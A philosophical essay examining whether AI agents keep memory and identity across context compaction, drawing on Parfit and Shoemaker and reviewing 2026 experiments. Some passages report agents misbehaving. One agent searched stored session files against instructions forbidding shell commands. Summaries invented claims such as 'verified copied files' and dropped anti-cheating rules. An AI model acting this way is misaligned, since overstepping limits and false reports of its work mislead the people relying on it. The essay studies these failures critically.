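For quasi-memory, Shoemaker requires a past "cognitive and sensory state" of being aware of the event. Applying this to an agent means substituting a state of the model, and for stage 1 the obvious candidate is its state as it processed the command and its result. Anyone who holds that only a conscious state can play this role would have to show that the model was conscious before asking whether it quasi-remembers anything.

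### The right kind of cause when a compactor writes the text

Shoemaker gave no general account of the right kind of cause and thought particular cases were easier to judge. Compaction is harder to judge than his cases, because another model may write the text that the later stage depends on.

One suggestion is that the one who had the experience must also produce the record, but this cannot be enough to make the record a memory. The student burned the formulae into his own palm and the woman wrote her own diary, and neither record is a memory. The agents that Li and colleagues trained would meet the requirement because they write their own summaries, while agents that rely on a separate summarizing model would not.

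A stricter suggestion is that nobody's judgment may come between the event and the memory. Gray had to understand Kent's story and decide how to retell it, and Kent had to take his word for it. A compactor likewise decides what to include and how to word it, and the next stage depends on those choices being right, even if the compactor is the agent's own model. This requirement rules out every summary but allows the verbatim tail, which the harness copies without interpreting it. It is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by memory, since it explains why both Kent and the reader of a diary fail to remember.

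A more permissive suggestion is that the right cause is whatever normally makes a creature's picture of its past depend on what happened to it. Shoemaker's brain-transplant example gives this some support. Surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the resulting man, "Brownson", makes memory claims that fit Brown's life. Shoemaker treats these claims as "M-connected" with Brown's past, meaning that they have the right kind of causal link to it, because the brain is what people normally remember with. If Brown's life had been different, Brownson's apparent memories would have differed correspondingly. In an agent designed around compaction, the summary could be the normal mechanism, and then it would not matter which model wrote it.

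Summaries do depend on the past in this way, but only coarsely. Stage 2's account would probably have been different if stage 1 had deleted a different kind of folder, but it would have been the same if the backups had belonged to another client, because the line does not mention whose they were. A chain of summaries is a chain of quasi-memories only on this permissive reading. On the stricter reading, it is a chain of reports, each of which may be accurate.

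### Reading the whole transcript

A defender of summaries can reply that an agent gets everything it knows about its past by reading, even within a single stage, because the harness sends the model the transcript with each call. Unless reading can count as remembering, the agent does not remember even a command it issued a minute ago. If reading the transcript counts as remembering, reading a summary seems to differ only in degree, because the summary is shorter and less exact.

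The best answer to this relies on the attention keys and values that the model caches. As long as those computed from the listing of "old_bk" remain in the cache, the model uses them whenever it relates later text to the listing. They look like a memory trace in Martin and Deutscher's sense, since the original processing produced them and they help produce what the model says later. After compaction, the harness no longer uses this trace for the removed history. The model encodes the summary as new text, which leaves a trace of reading *about* the deletion. Compaction would then replace memory with testimony, which is different in kind.

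But a cache need not last as long as a stage. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) writes that some providers let developers mark an opening stretch of the conversation so that the system can reload its processed form, at roughly a tenth of the cost of recomputing it. When the cache is gone, the model computes that stretch again from the text. The keys and values depend only on the tokens and the model's weights, so an unchanged transcript yields the same keys and values, apart from tiny numerical differences.

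If memory required the original cache, an agent could lose all its memories because the provider cleared some storage. Its behavior would not change, since the model would be working from the same values.

A causal theorist might accept this consequence. In one of Martin and Deutscher's cases, a man completely forgets an event, and someone later implants an apparent memory in him that matches it by coincidence. They deny that he remembers, even though his apparent memory is accurate, so on their view two identical states can differ in whether they are memories. But the rebuilt cache matches the old one because the transcript preserves the original command and listing, which determine the cache's values. A closer comparison would be a metal box whose contents someone restored from an exact copy, and it would be strange to say that its owner had permanently lost her past.

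The argument from the cache therefore fails if it depends on one particular cache surviving. A summary still differs from the full transcript, because the model can rebuild its earlier state from the transcript but not from a summary. The summary puts the model into a new state that lacks whatever the compactor omitted.

Requiring exact rebuilding would be too strict a test of memory. Clearing one old tool result changes the values for the text after it, and even the verbatim tail gets new values once it follows a summary. By this test, the smallest cut near the start of a transcript would end the agent's memory of nearly everything that followed, and human memory would fail too. It is more useful to compare keeping the original words with replacing them with an account. An agent that still has its own command and the result in context has the record that the event produced, while an agent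 with a summary has only what a compactor wrote about that record. The defender is right that reading does not disqualify a model from remembering, but this does not show that a summary is as good as the transcript.

### An agent that denied its own compaction

Waites tested whether an agent can recognize that it has been compacted. In his system, a second agent, which he calls a homunculus, monitors how many tokens the first agent is using. Once the count passes a threshold, the homunculus has another model summarize the first agent's context. The first agent has no information about the homunculus. Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message would trigger compaction. According to the log, the summarizing model received 3,404 tokens and produced 541.

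Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent explained correctly what compaction is and said that none had happened yet. It agreed that its context contained a summary and described the contents accurately. When he asked how the summary got there, the agent called it a "briefing or recap" from the system at the start of the conversation, and repeated this when pressed. Waites then added one line of metadata that gave the number of compactions so far. With the same model and prompts, the agent answered that it had been through one compaction and cited the metadata as its source.

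Waites thinks the agent's first answer was right in a sense, because compaction happens between turns and, for the agent, time begins with the summary. He compares his question to asking someone, "did you experience being asleep?" To notice the change, the agent would have to remember having no summary and then having one, and compaction erases that memory. The comparison with sleep is only partly apt, because people usually wake up recognizing the previous evening as their own, while this agent mistook the record of its earlier conversation for background information someone had given it.

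The agent's mistake fits the view that a summary is testimony, but does not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the clues people use to judge whether they are remembering, such as how detailed an apparent memory is, from the facts that determine whether they are. People can therefore misjudge whether they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he is inventing a scene when he is painting one he saw as a child, and many would say that he remembers it without realizing. Likewise, the agent could have had a link to its earlier stage while denying that it did. The corrected answer is no better evidence that the agent had access to its past, since the agent relied on the compaction count. If the count had been wrong, the answer would probably have been wrong too.

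The question was also about compaction, not the earlier conversation. The officer in Reid's story can remember the flogging without knowing how his brain stored it. Likewise, an agent might not notice that a compactor had rewritten its history and still correctly regard the events in it as its own. To find out whether the agent regarded them that way, Waites would have had to ask it whether it had done the things in the summary itself or had only learned about them.

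Waites reports one exchange with one unnamed model, after a compaction that a single message had triggered. The exchange shows that an agent can describe its summary correctly and still be wrong about where it came from, but not how often agents make this mistake or whether they would make it after hours of work. Waites used the label "context-summary", and a label such as "your earlier work" might have led to a different answer.

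### False entries

Locke worried about false memories. In his chapter on identity, he asked why a mind might not seem to remember doing something that it never did and that some other agent perhaps did. We believe our dreams while we are having them, and he could find nothing in the nature of things to rule out a similar error about our past actions. He trusted that God, being good, would not let such an error transfer one person's reward or punishment to another. Users of AI agents have no comparable assurance that compactors will avoid such errors.

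Suppose stage 1 never checked the copied files against the originals, but the compactor writes "verified copied files" in the summary. Nothing in the text distinguishes this line from the true one about the backups, so stage 2 may tell the client in good faith that it checked the files. The line still doesn't link stage 2 to stage 1, because stage 1 did no checking for stage 2 to remember. Sutton and Windhorst report a finding by Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues that people, too, can have the experience of remembering events that never occurred. If the experience alone were enough for a link, a vivid enough delusion could make someone the same person as Napoleon.

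A false line in a summary does not break a link that other lines support. Stage 2's summary includes an invented check, but it also correctly mentions the deletion, and that line still supports the link.

Partial mistakes are harder to judge. The philosopher Sarah Robins distinguishes misremembering, in which some information from the event survives in an inaccurate memory, from confabulating, in which none does. "Deleted temporary files, 40 GB freed" would be a case of misremembering, since the act and the amount are right but the description of the files is wrong. Martin and Deutscher's "limits of accuracy" allow some errors but don't specify how many. Sutton and Windhorst suggest the standard depends on the purpose, so a court needs a closer match than friends reminiscing. Stage 2 can safely rely on the wrong description if it only needs free disk space, but the client can't rely on it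 to find out what happened to her backups.

Accuracy is necessary for a link but not sufficient. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car crash in poor light, remembers it as blue, and comes to remember it as green after someone corrects him. His memory improves, but on Martin and Deutscher's theory he does not remember the color, because this detail comes from the correction, not the crash. The same would apply if a compactor correctly guessed that stage 1 had checked the files. The entry would be true, but the checking would have played no part in producing it.

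An entry can also be true of another agent, which was the other half of Locke's worry. Shoemaker imagines that people store memories in their blood, so that a transfusion gives the patient quasi-memories of a few of the donor's actions. He says the patient remains who he was and the actions are still the donor's. Something similar could happen if a helper agent deleted the backups and its report became part of the main agent's history. Stage 2 might then read "deleted backup folder" and assume that stage 1 had deleted it. The entry would be accurate about the folder and partly caused by the deletion, but it would connect stage 2 to the helper's past, not stage 1's.

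## How much must survive for a link to hold

Stage 3 of the migration starts with two facts from stage 2: the copying is 80% complete, and the database uses the schema that stage 2 set up. Stage 2 may have made hundreds of other decisions that the summary omits. If a summary can count as memory, then whether stage 3 has a direct link to stage 2 depends on how much memory a link requires.

### Three standards

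The most generous standard is that one memory is enough. Neither the relation R(*x*, *y*) nor Reid's story requires more than that.

Parfit's own standard, strong connectedness, requires enough direct psychological connections over every day. A person today and a person yesterday might share several thousand such connections, or only one. Parfit did not think anyone could plausibly define "enough" precisely, but he said that at least half the number that hold over every day "in the lives of nearly every actual person" would be enough. Because he said only that half is sufficient, his standard leaves open whether someone with 45% of the usual number has enough.

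A third standard has no threshold. Two stages are connected to whatever degree their memories and other psychological features overlap. Parfit's theory also includes this relation, as plain connectedness, and he thought it more important, in theory and in practice, than the continuity he built from it. In his 1973 essay, he defined "continuous with" as a relation without degrees, so of the two, only connectedness can be stronger or weaker.

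### Half of what?

Parfit's baseline is the normal human day. An agent has no equivalent, so someone has to choose a baseline, and the obvious candidates work badly. One is the overlap between two successive model calls within a stage, but these share almost their entire context, so nearly every summary would fall short. If the baseline is instead whatever the harness normally carries across a boundary, even a very poor compactor will pass, because its own usual performance sets the standard.

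*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes criteria for digital agents modeled on psychological continuity and connectedness. The criteria require clusters of core characteristics that change slowly, if at all, but allow more superficial characteristics to change. They do not specify how many memories must survive. An agent could remain cautious and polite through a compaction that removed every record of its work.

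The period over which memories are counted matters as much as the number that must survive. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks and varied how soon the harness compacted their context. At the lowest setting, 160,000 tokens, agents using OpenAI's GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Two of the three sets of tasks had a ten-hour limit. An agent can therefore go through more than twenty compactions in a day, and it might keep well over half of its memories each time but almost none of the memories it began with by the end of the day.

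### What the chain reply tolerates

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each stage ends with 100 items of memory, and each item has a 0.8 probability of surviving the next boundary, independently of the others. The new stage then adds its own items to bring the total back to 100. The expected number of stage 1's items remaining after *k* boundaries is 100 × 0.8ᵏ.

| Boundaries crossed | Items left from stage 1, on average |
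|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 41 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 |

If 50 shared items are enough for strong connectedness, each stage is strongly connected to the one before. The number of items that survive a boundary averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so it practically never drops below 50. Strong connectedness to stage 1 typically ends at the fourth boundary, and after the twentieth there is a 31% chance that nothing from stage 1 remains. The chain of strong connections still links the later stages to stage 1, as its defenders intended.

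Now suppose the 100 items form a single block, which at each boundary either survives intact, with probability 0.8, or is lost entirely. The average retention is still 80%, but the chance that the block survives all twenty boundaries is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In the other 98.8% of cases, nothing survives at least one boundary, and the chain breaks there even if one memory is enough for a link.

Losses may also fall between these extremes, for example if a compactor tends to keep or drop all the items on a topic together. The table below includes a case with ten blocks of ten items each.

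| Pattern of loss | Average kept at each boundary | Chance that all 20 boundaries keep at least half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate items | 80% | practically 100% |
| ten blocks of ten | 80% | 88% |
| one block of 100 | 80% | 1.2% |

An average retention rate therefore can't show whether a chain is intact. We also need to know how often a single boundary loses nearly everything.

The model's fixed survival rate is a simplification too. Some of the agents that Salle and colleagues tested had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The rules appeared once, at the start, so they stayed in the agent's context only if each summary restated them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

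If every compaction had removed rules at the same rate as the first, fewer than 0.1 of the three rules would have remained by the tenth summary, but about 1.07 did. The average combines models that performed very differently, which may explain part of the gap. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51 rules on average and never all three, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73 on average and all three in 80% of compactions.

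### Choosing what to count

These calculations assume that we know what counts as an item. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to whoever builds the model, so an item can be as small as a token or as large as an entire tool result.

Token count is a poor measure of how much memory survives. If a link required half the tokens to survive, compaction on the scale of Anthropic's example would break it whatever the summary contained. But five words recording that the agent deleted a folder may matter more to the later stage than a 5,000-token listing of what the folder held.

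Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a shorter record can preserve exactly as much as a longer one. Suppose an agent must remember which of 1,024 possible files it has checked. Giving each file a distinct name takes 10 bits per name, so if the agent has checked every file, a list of their names takes 10,240 bits. A row of yes-or-no marks, one for each file in an agreed order, preserves the same facts in 1,024 bits, a tenth of the length.

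Two records of the same length can also preserve very different amounts, so the compression ratio does not measure how much memory is retained. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether items belonged to the set. After compaction, the answers were wrong about as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing membership, had a much lower error rate at the same size.

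The result also depends on the questions that come later. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, note that two compaction methods with the same size limit and average loss can perform quite differently on the questions that matter. One short summary of stage 1 might record the deleted folder, and another of equal length might list the tables copied so far. The second could be more useful for the rest of the migration, but only the first would help the client learn what happened to her backups.

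Even within one set of summaries, retention varies with the kind of instruction. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and identified 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. If these rates held at every compaction, about 53% of the instructions about what to build would survive ten compactions, but only about 1% of those about what to leave alone. The actual figures may differ, since the study measured only the next summary.

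Instructions are not memories of past actions, but Parfit also counts intentions and beliefs as connections, which changes the result again. If stage 2 plans to copy the invoices next and stage 3 copies them, that intention connects the two stages. A summary made up entirely of next steps could provide dozens of such connections, so stage 3 might be strongly connected to stage 2 in Parfit's sense without remembering anything stage 2 did.

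A persisting belief can link two stages of an agent even if it is false. If both stages receive the false line "verified copied files", their shared belief that someone checked the files connects them. A persisting error can therefore strengthen a psychological chain while making the agent's account of its past less accurate.

Parfit added that connections should count for more when they are distinctive. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so this memory does little to connect anyone today with a particular person yesterday. By the same reasoning, a model's knowledge of database commands should count for little, because every agent running on that model shares it.

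Another option is to count finished tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs in which an agent completed a long task, has each model compact the context partway through, and checks whether the same working agent can still finish. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 68.5%, against an average of 56.7%. These scores measure whether the summary is useful, but an agent can finish without remembering much. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether compaction came early or late, even though rules were disappearing from the summaries. They think this is largely because the agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files.

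### What a summary of a summary cannot recover

A summary made only from the previous summary cannot contain more information about stage 1 than the previous summary did. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which Colaco and Lahjouji apply to compaction in general. In symbols, suppose M₂ depends only on M₁, and M₃ only on M₂. Then:

I(H₁; M₃) ≤ I(H₁; M₂) ≤ I(H₁; M₁)

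H₁ is the history of stage 1, and I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces our uncertainty about A.

Suppose the migrating agent works for eight clients, each equally likely to own the deleted backups. Identifying the owner takes 3 bits of information, which M₁ does not contain. If the compactor wrote a client's name into M₂ anyway, it would be right one time in eight, and the name would provide no information about the real owner. M₂ could be longer and more detailed than M₁ and still contain no more information about what happened in stage 1.

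In practice, M₂ can regain a lost detail if it reappears in the history of stage 2, for example when the client asks for her backups or the agent opens an archive of its old messages. Without such a source, compaction errors "are silent, they compound, and they cannot be recovered" (*SemaClaw*, 2026).

Some loss becomes unavoidable as the stages accumulate, because summaries stay short. A summary of 2,500 tokens that covered twenty stages equally would have 125 tokens for each. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate for any memory that is too small for the question. In simplified notation:

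error rate ≥ (U − B − 1) / log₂ N

*U* is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, *B* is the size of the memory in bits, and *N* is the number of possible answers. With 1,024 equally likely answers, *U* and log₂ *N* are both 10. If the memory has only 4 bits, at least half the agent's answers will be wrong, however the compactor uses those bits.

These results mean that direct links to stage 1 can only weaken unless something outside the summaries restores them. The chain can still hold, because at each boundary the compactor reads the most recent stage's history directly. The new summary can therefore contain plenty about that stage even if it has lost everything about stage 1. The chain breaks only if too little of the latest history reaches the new summary, and the inequality does not imply that this must ever happen.

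### The one-message tail

Any harness that keeps a verbatim tail meets the one-memory standard, whether its summary is good or empty. With a one-message tail and no summary, stage 3 of the migration might start with only its fixed prompt and the line "copied table 212 of 265". That line would link it to stage 2. A similar line would link stage 2 to stage 1, and the chain would reach back to the deletion even though stages 2 and 3 had received no information about it.

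Most readers assume that Reid's officer remembers many things about being a boy, so a defender can't use their acceptance of the example to show that one memory is enough. Parfit discusses a case, based on one by Bernard Williams, that removes this assumption. A surgeon destroys a man's memories while he is conscious and in pain, and replaces them with delusions of being Napoleon. Throughout the operation, the man remembers the last few moments, much as an agent keeps its verbatim tail. These short-term memories form an overlapping chain from the original man to the one who thinks he is Napoleon.

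Parfit broke the chain by adding a moment of unconsciousness after the other memories had gone. If one memory were enough for a link, and identity required only a chain of such links, the original man would become the deluded patient unless he blacked out, in which case he would cease to exist. It is hard to believe that his survival depends on a brief blackout when he loses all his earlier memories either way.

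The one-memory standard also links agents that should remain separate. If a harness copied a single message from one agent's transcript into another's context, the second agent would have a memory from the first agent's past. A defender could say that the copied message has the wrong kind of cause. But the harness copies an agent's own recent messages in the same way during compaction, so the defender would need to explain the difference without assuming which contexts belong to the same agent.

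Strong connectedness handles these cases better, but only if we measure it over a long enough period. From one moment to the next, Williams's patient keeps most of what he had. A harness that always keeps the last 20 messages preserves 19 of them each time a new one arrives, but after 20 new messages, none of the original ones remain. If we treated every message as a new stage, each stage would be strongly connected to the one before, and we would never find a break using a standard of one half. Parfit avoided this by counting connections over a day. For agents, someone would have to choose a comparable period or place the boundaries between stages where a substantial loss can occur.

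### Where to draw the line

Another objection to any cut-off is the ancient *sorites* paradox, in which someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain and no single removal seems to stop it from being a heap. If 50 items make a link and 49 do not, a trivial line about a disk's name could decide whether stage 3 belongs to the chain. But if one line can never make the difference, we could delete the lines one at a time and the link would survive an empty summary.

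Parfit raised the same problem with a series of imaginary operations he called the Psychological Spectrum. In the mildest, a surgeon replaces a few of his memories with Napoleon's, and in the most extreme, all of them. It is hard to believe that he would survive one operation but not the next, which differs only slightly. But if no small difference can matter, he survives them all, including the one that leaves no psychological connection with his past.

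We can simply decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. Parfit recognized that this kind of answer seems unsatisfactory for questions about ourselves. Someone who knows that the patient will be in agony after an operation wants to know whether he will feel it, and deciding how to use a word does not seem to answer him. In his 1982 article, Parfit observed that we tend to think such questions must have all-or-nothing answers, although we can imagine the connections holding to every degree.

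Those who think that identity just consists in such connections can reply that the question is empty in the middle of the spectrum, where it is neither true that the patient will be me nor true that he will be someone else. On their view, anyone who knows exactly which connections hold knows everything there is to know. For an agent, the transcripts and summaries would show which records reached stage 3. If the number of those records is borderline, no further fact about the agent would settle whether there is really a link.

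This reply is easier to accept for agents than for people, at least if agents do not have experiences. We resist it largely because we think of future pain, which such agents would not feel. One operator could stipulate that a link requires half of the recorded actions to survive, and another with different needs could choose a different figure. If agents can suffer, a stipulated answer would be as unsatisfying for them as it is for us.

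Others treat connection as a matter of degree, with no cut-off. In the model with 100 separate items, stage 2 is connected to stage 1 to degree 0.8, stage 4 to degree 0.51 and stage 21 to degree 0.01. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, explain that for Parfit identity is all-or-nothing, but the psychological relation that matters is graded, and our future selves have less and less of it over time. On this view, deleting one line weakens the connection slightly, so there is no sharp boundary for a sorites argument to challenge. The one-message tail is no longer a problem either, because it provides only a very weak connection.

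However, a graded connection cannot be identity. The general cannot be 1% the same person as the boy, and connections of degree 0.8 at every step can leave almost no connection after twenty. Someone who relies only on degrees therefore avoids Reid's contradiction by giving up the claim that memory determines personal identity. Parfit could accept this because he thought identity was not what mattered.

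A chain theorist who wants to keep degrees could instead score a whole chain by its weakest link. Over twenty boundaries, the chain with 100 separate items would typically score a little above 0.7, because its worst boundary would keep more than 70 of them. The chain with a single block would fall to zero the first time the block vanished, and a chain of one-message tails would never score above 0.01. Two chains joined end to end would get the score of the weaker one, so this measure would keep something like the transitivity that direct connections lack. The score would still depend on what we counted. The same twenty boundaries might score high if we counted what the agent remembered about what it was building, and low if we counted what it remembered about what its user had told it to leave alone.

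## What experiments find is kept, lost and invented

Whether a chain of summaries stays connected depends on how much each compaction loses and whether the losses come one at a time or all together. Several experiments published in 2026 bear on this. In some, researchers plant facts and look for them later. In others, they let the agent try to finish its task, and in one they trace the lines of each summary to their sources.

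### Ten facts and 108 compactions

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) took a single agent through 108 compactions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. It first read a file of ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, and Saha then deleted the file. The agent audited 64 source files over the next sixteen phases, and in a closing phase it had to write the ten facts into its report. Saha designed the test so that the facts could reach the report only through the summaries.

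The first summary contained none of the ten items on the list. Of all 108 summaries, 106 contained none and two contained all ten. Those two came one after the other, after the agent ran a search to reorient itself and happened to bring the list back into its context. The next summary left the list out again.

Each summary contained either all of the facts or none of them. This matches the single-block pattern in the simple model of 100 items. However, the facts arrived as one list in one file, which probably made it easier for the compactor to drop them together. Ten facts learned at different times might have disappeared one by one.

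The memory chain may have held at the first boundary despite this result. The agent carried on with its audit, so its summaries presumably included something about the work, and a single line about an audited file would have met the one-memory standard. Strong connectedness is harder to assess, because Saha counted only the ten facts and nobody knows how many other items each stage could have passed on. The experiment does show that related items can vanish together at one boundary, which is how a chain that looks safe on average can break.

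Saha also ran a second version, in which the harness put the ten facts back into the context after each of the 138 compactions, so the compactor could read them each time it wrote a summary. Even so, 85 summaries contained none of the facts, and the other 53 contained all ten. The first three summaries had none, 53 of the next 63 had all ten, and the last 72 had none. Saha did not predict this change and does not fully explain it. The results show that a fact's absence from a summary does not mean the previous stage lacked it.

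Both agents reported all ten facts at the end, but neither got them from a summary. The first searched the harness's stored session files and copied the facts out, although the instructions for every phase ruled out shell commands. Saha treats its score as invalid. The second received the facts from the harness, which supplied the same ten at every stage, like a fixed prompt, whatever the previous stage had done. The second agent's having them at the end is therefore no evidence of a link between stages.

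The second agent also started to invent things. Only the conversation recorded which files belonged to which phase, and this information degraded over many compactions. The agent skipped two phases. Later it was working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206", although the audit had only sixteen phases and 64 files, and it searched its old session files 37 times for a specification that had never existed. The summaries carried the false numbering through each compaction. An earlier pilot had produced a similar error after only two compactions, when a summary included the line "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but none of the facts.

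The pilot's error is a false report about memory. A stage that trusted the summary would believe it knew the ten facts until someone asked for one. "Phase 52" is a false belief that lasted, so by Parfit's standard it connected the stages that shared it. It could not have been a memory, because no stage had been given a Phase 52.

Saha ran each version only once, with one small model. Larger models may be better at choosing what to keep. Saha counted a fact only if its exact wording appeared, which would have missed any paraphrases, though a spot check found none.

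### Asking about 2,000 facts

Researchers can also test what has survived by questioning the model. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug facts, each stating how strongly a numbered compound acts on a numbered target. With the whole list in its context, the model answered every test question correctly. They then had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a factor of 36.7, and asked about 20 facts chosen at random. It answered eight correctly and none incorrectly, and said it no longer had the information for the other twelve.

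The 40% is hard to accept as an estimate for the whole list. It would mean that the summary preserved about 800 facts in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. A value such as "47.3" takes four characters even without the compound and target it belongs to. Zahn and Chana also ran this test with only one random selection. In a separate comparison of several models, they report that the same model answered 25% of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after fivefold, tenfold or twentyfold compression, which makes 40% at a factor of 36.7 implausible. Heavy summarizing probably loses most of a list of unrelated values, as the limits on a small memory would suggest.

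The model gave no wrong answers, whereas Saha's agent invented an entire phase. Twenty questions are too few to rule out invention, since a model that answered wrongly 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving no wrong answers in twenty tries. The tasks also differed. A question about a numbered compound has one definite answer, which the summary either contains or does not, and the model could say that it did not know. The auditing agent had to choose which file to open next, which required some view of where it was in the audit. In another of Zahn and Chana's tests, a model whose summaries had dropped a project's rules did not mention a gap and kept working with ordinary defaults.

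An agent that truthfully answers "I don't have that information" is like the general who has forgotten the flogging. This kind of forgetting leaves fewer direct connections between stages, but it adds nothing false to what remains.

### Finishing the task after compaction

*CompAct-Bench* tests summaries by what an agent can do with them. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without compaction: 79 web searches for hard-to-find facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks involving files and tools. The benchmark stops one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and a compactor shortens the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continues from the summary, with the original task instruction and the files as they stood at that point. It can take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

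Twelve models were each tested as the compactor. The agent finished 68.5% of the tasks with Claude Opus 5, 46.0% with the weakest model, and 56.7% on average. Compaction probably did not cause every failure, since an agent that has solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth. The limit on actions also makes the test strict, because an agent that stops to rediscover something may run out of actions when a few more would have let it finish.

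The averages combine opposite trends. The later the compaction came, the worse the agent did at search and the better it did at coding. The researchers think this depends on where the progress is stored. A search agent's progress is what it has read and ruled out, nearly all of which is in the context. A coding agent has been changing the files in a repository, which compaction does not change. To check this, they ran the coding tasks with no history and no summary, once from the half-finished repository and once from the original one.

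| Point in the run | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, changed files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

At the last point, an agent with no record of the earlier work still finished 71.9% of the coding tasks, though nothing in its context linked it to the earlier stage by any of the three standards of connection. At the first point, the agent did slightly better without a summary than it did on average with one. Finishing a task is therefore weak evidence that a later stage has a direct link to an earlier one, at least where the work leaves its results in files. It is better evidence in search, where the earlier findings can reach the later stage almost only through the summary.

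The office tasks fit neither trend. The agent did best when compaction came halfway through, and it finished only 32% of these tasks on average. Success ranged from 8% with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro as the compactor to 56% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5, which did best in the other two groups, reached 40%. The office tasks had by far the longest histories, averaging about 123,000 tokens for a complete run, which may be why they were harder. This group had only 25 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 20% to 60%, so its ranking of compactors could easily change with more tasks.

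### Omission and distortion

In a failed *CompAct-Bench* run, the agent either uses up its actions or stops early with a wrong or incomplete result. *CompAct-Bench* compares the summaries from failed runs with the histories they replaced and finds two ways a summary can mislead an agent.

One is omission. If the migrating agent's summary does not mention that it has already copied the invoices, the next stage may copy them again. Failed runs whose summaries left out something critical repeated finished work more often than other failed runs, by 18.2 percentage points. Such an agent usually acts sensibly given what it knows, but it uses its limited actions to get back to where it was.

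The other is distortion. If the summary changes "the copied files seem fine so far" to "verified copied files", the next stage has no reason to check them and may declare the job done. Failed runs in which the summary distorted a goal or constraint were 10.5 percentage points more likely to commit to something unverified. Summaries presented a tentative finding as settled in 56.7% of the runs that stopped early, compared with 46.0% of those that ran out of actions.

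These figures are associations within failed runs, and one summary can contain several kinds of error, so they do not show how often each error causes a failure. The difference between omission and distortion still matters for memory. Omission reduces the number of connections and can eventually break a link, but the connections that remain may be good. Distortion can leave the number of lines in the summary unchanged while some of them no longer record anything the earlier stage did. Counting lines would therefore detect omission but not distortion.

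The agent also has more trouble recovering from distortion than from missing information. A stage that lacks information can often tell that it needs to look something up, but false information gives it no such cue.

### Entries without a source

Min and Chen measured how much of a summary has no identifiable source. They examined 667 summaries written by the compactor of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, during everyday tasks in simulated apps. The summaries contained 26,881 entries under five headings. A judging model decided whether each entry contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. By this test, 17.9% of the entries had no source.

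| Heading in the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

More than half of the entries are identifiers, such as file names and account numbers, which the compactor mostly copies faithfully. Excluding them raises the share of entries without a source to about 35%. This helps reconcile the experiments on invention. Zahn and Chana asked only about exact values, which a compactor tends to copy correctly or leave out. Saha's agent lost track of what it was supposed to do next, and Min and Chen found the fewest sources for that kind of content.

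The 17.9% is an upper bound, because the judge often failed to recognize a source. Of the entries that annotators had labeled as having a source, it identified only 64.2%. Counting the previous summary as a source has the opposite effect, because something the compactor invents at the first boundary then has a source at the second. The share without a source falls from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones, but this does not necessarily mean that the compactor becomes more faithful. The effect is limited, however, because only 20.5% of the decisions and open tasks that lacked a source reappeared in the next summary.

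Decisions and open tasks that did have a source hardly lasted longer. Only 22.6% of them were still there one summary later, and 10.1% after three. Some were rightly dropped because the task was finished, and the matching method would miss entries that the compactor had thoroughly reworded. Even so, a measure of connectedness based on the plans and decisions that two stages share would show most of them changing from one summary to the next.

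Unsupported entries in a summary can affect what the agent does. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent had been carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Tool outputs supported four of these entries and contradicted three, and the other 22 had no support. In one run, a user asked how much she had sent to her roommates. The summary gave one person's total as $531, which did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved, and the agent used that figure in its answer. In another, the summary of a refund task included an added instruction to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted an answer although the task did not call for one.

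Agents probably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so the 29 cases show how errors reached the agent but not how risky it is to act on a summary. The 35 failures came from only ten scenarios, and nine of them came from a single scenario. Language models traced the failures, though two independent rounds agreed on whether each failure had followed an entry. Removing the unsourced entries provides stronger evidence. When Min and Chen did this at every boundary, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across all four combinations of model and benchmark.

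### Why an unsourced plan need not be a false memory

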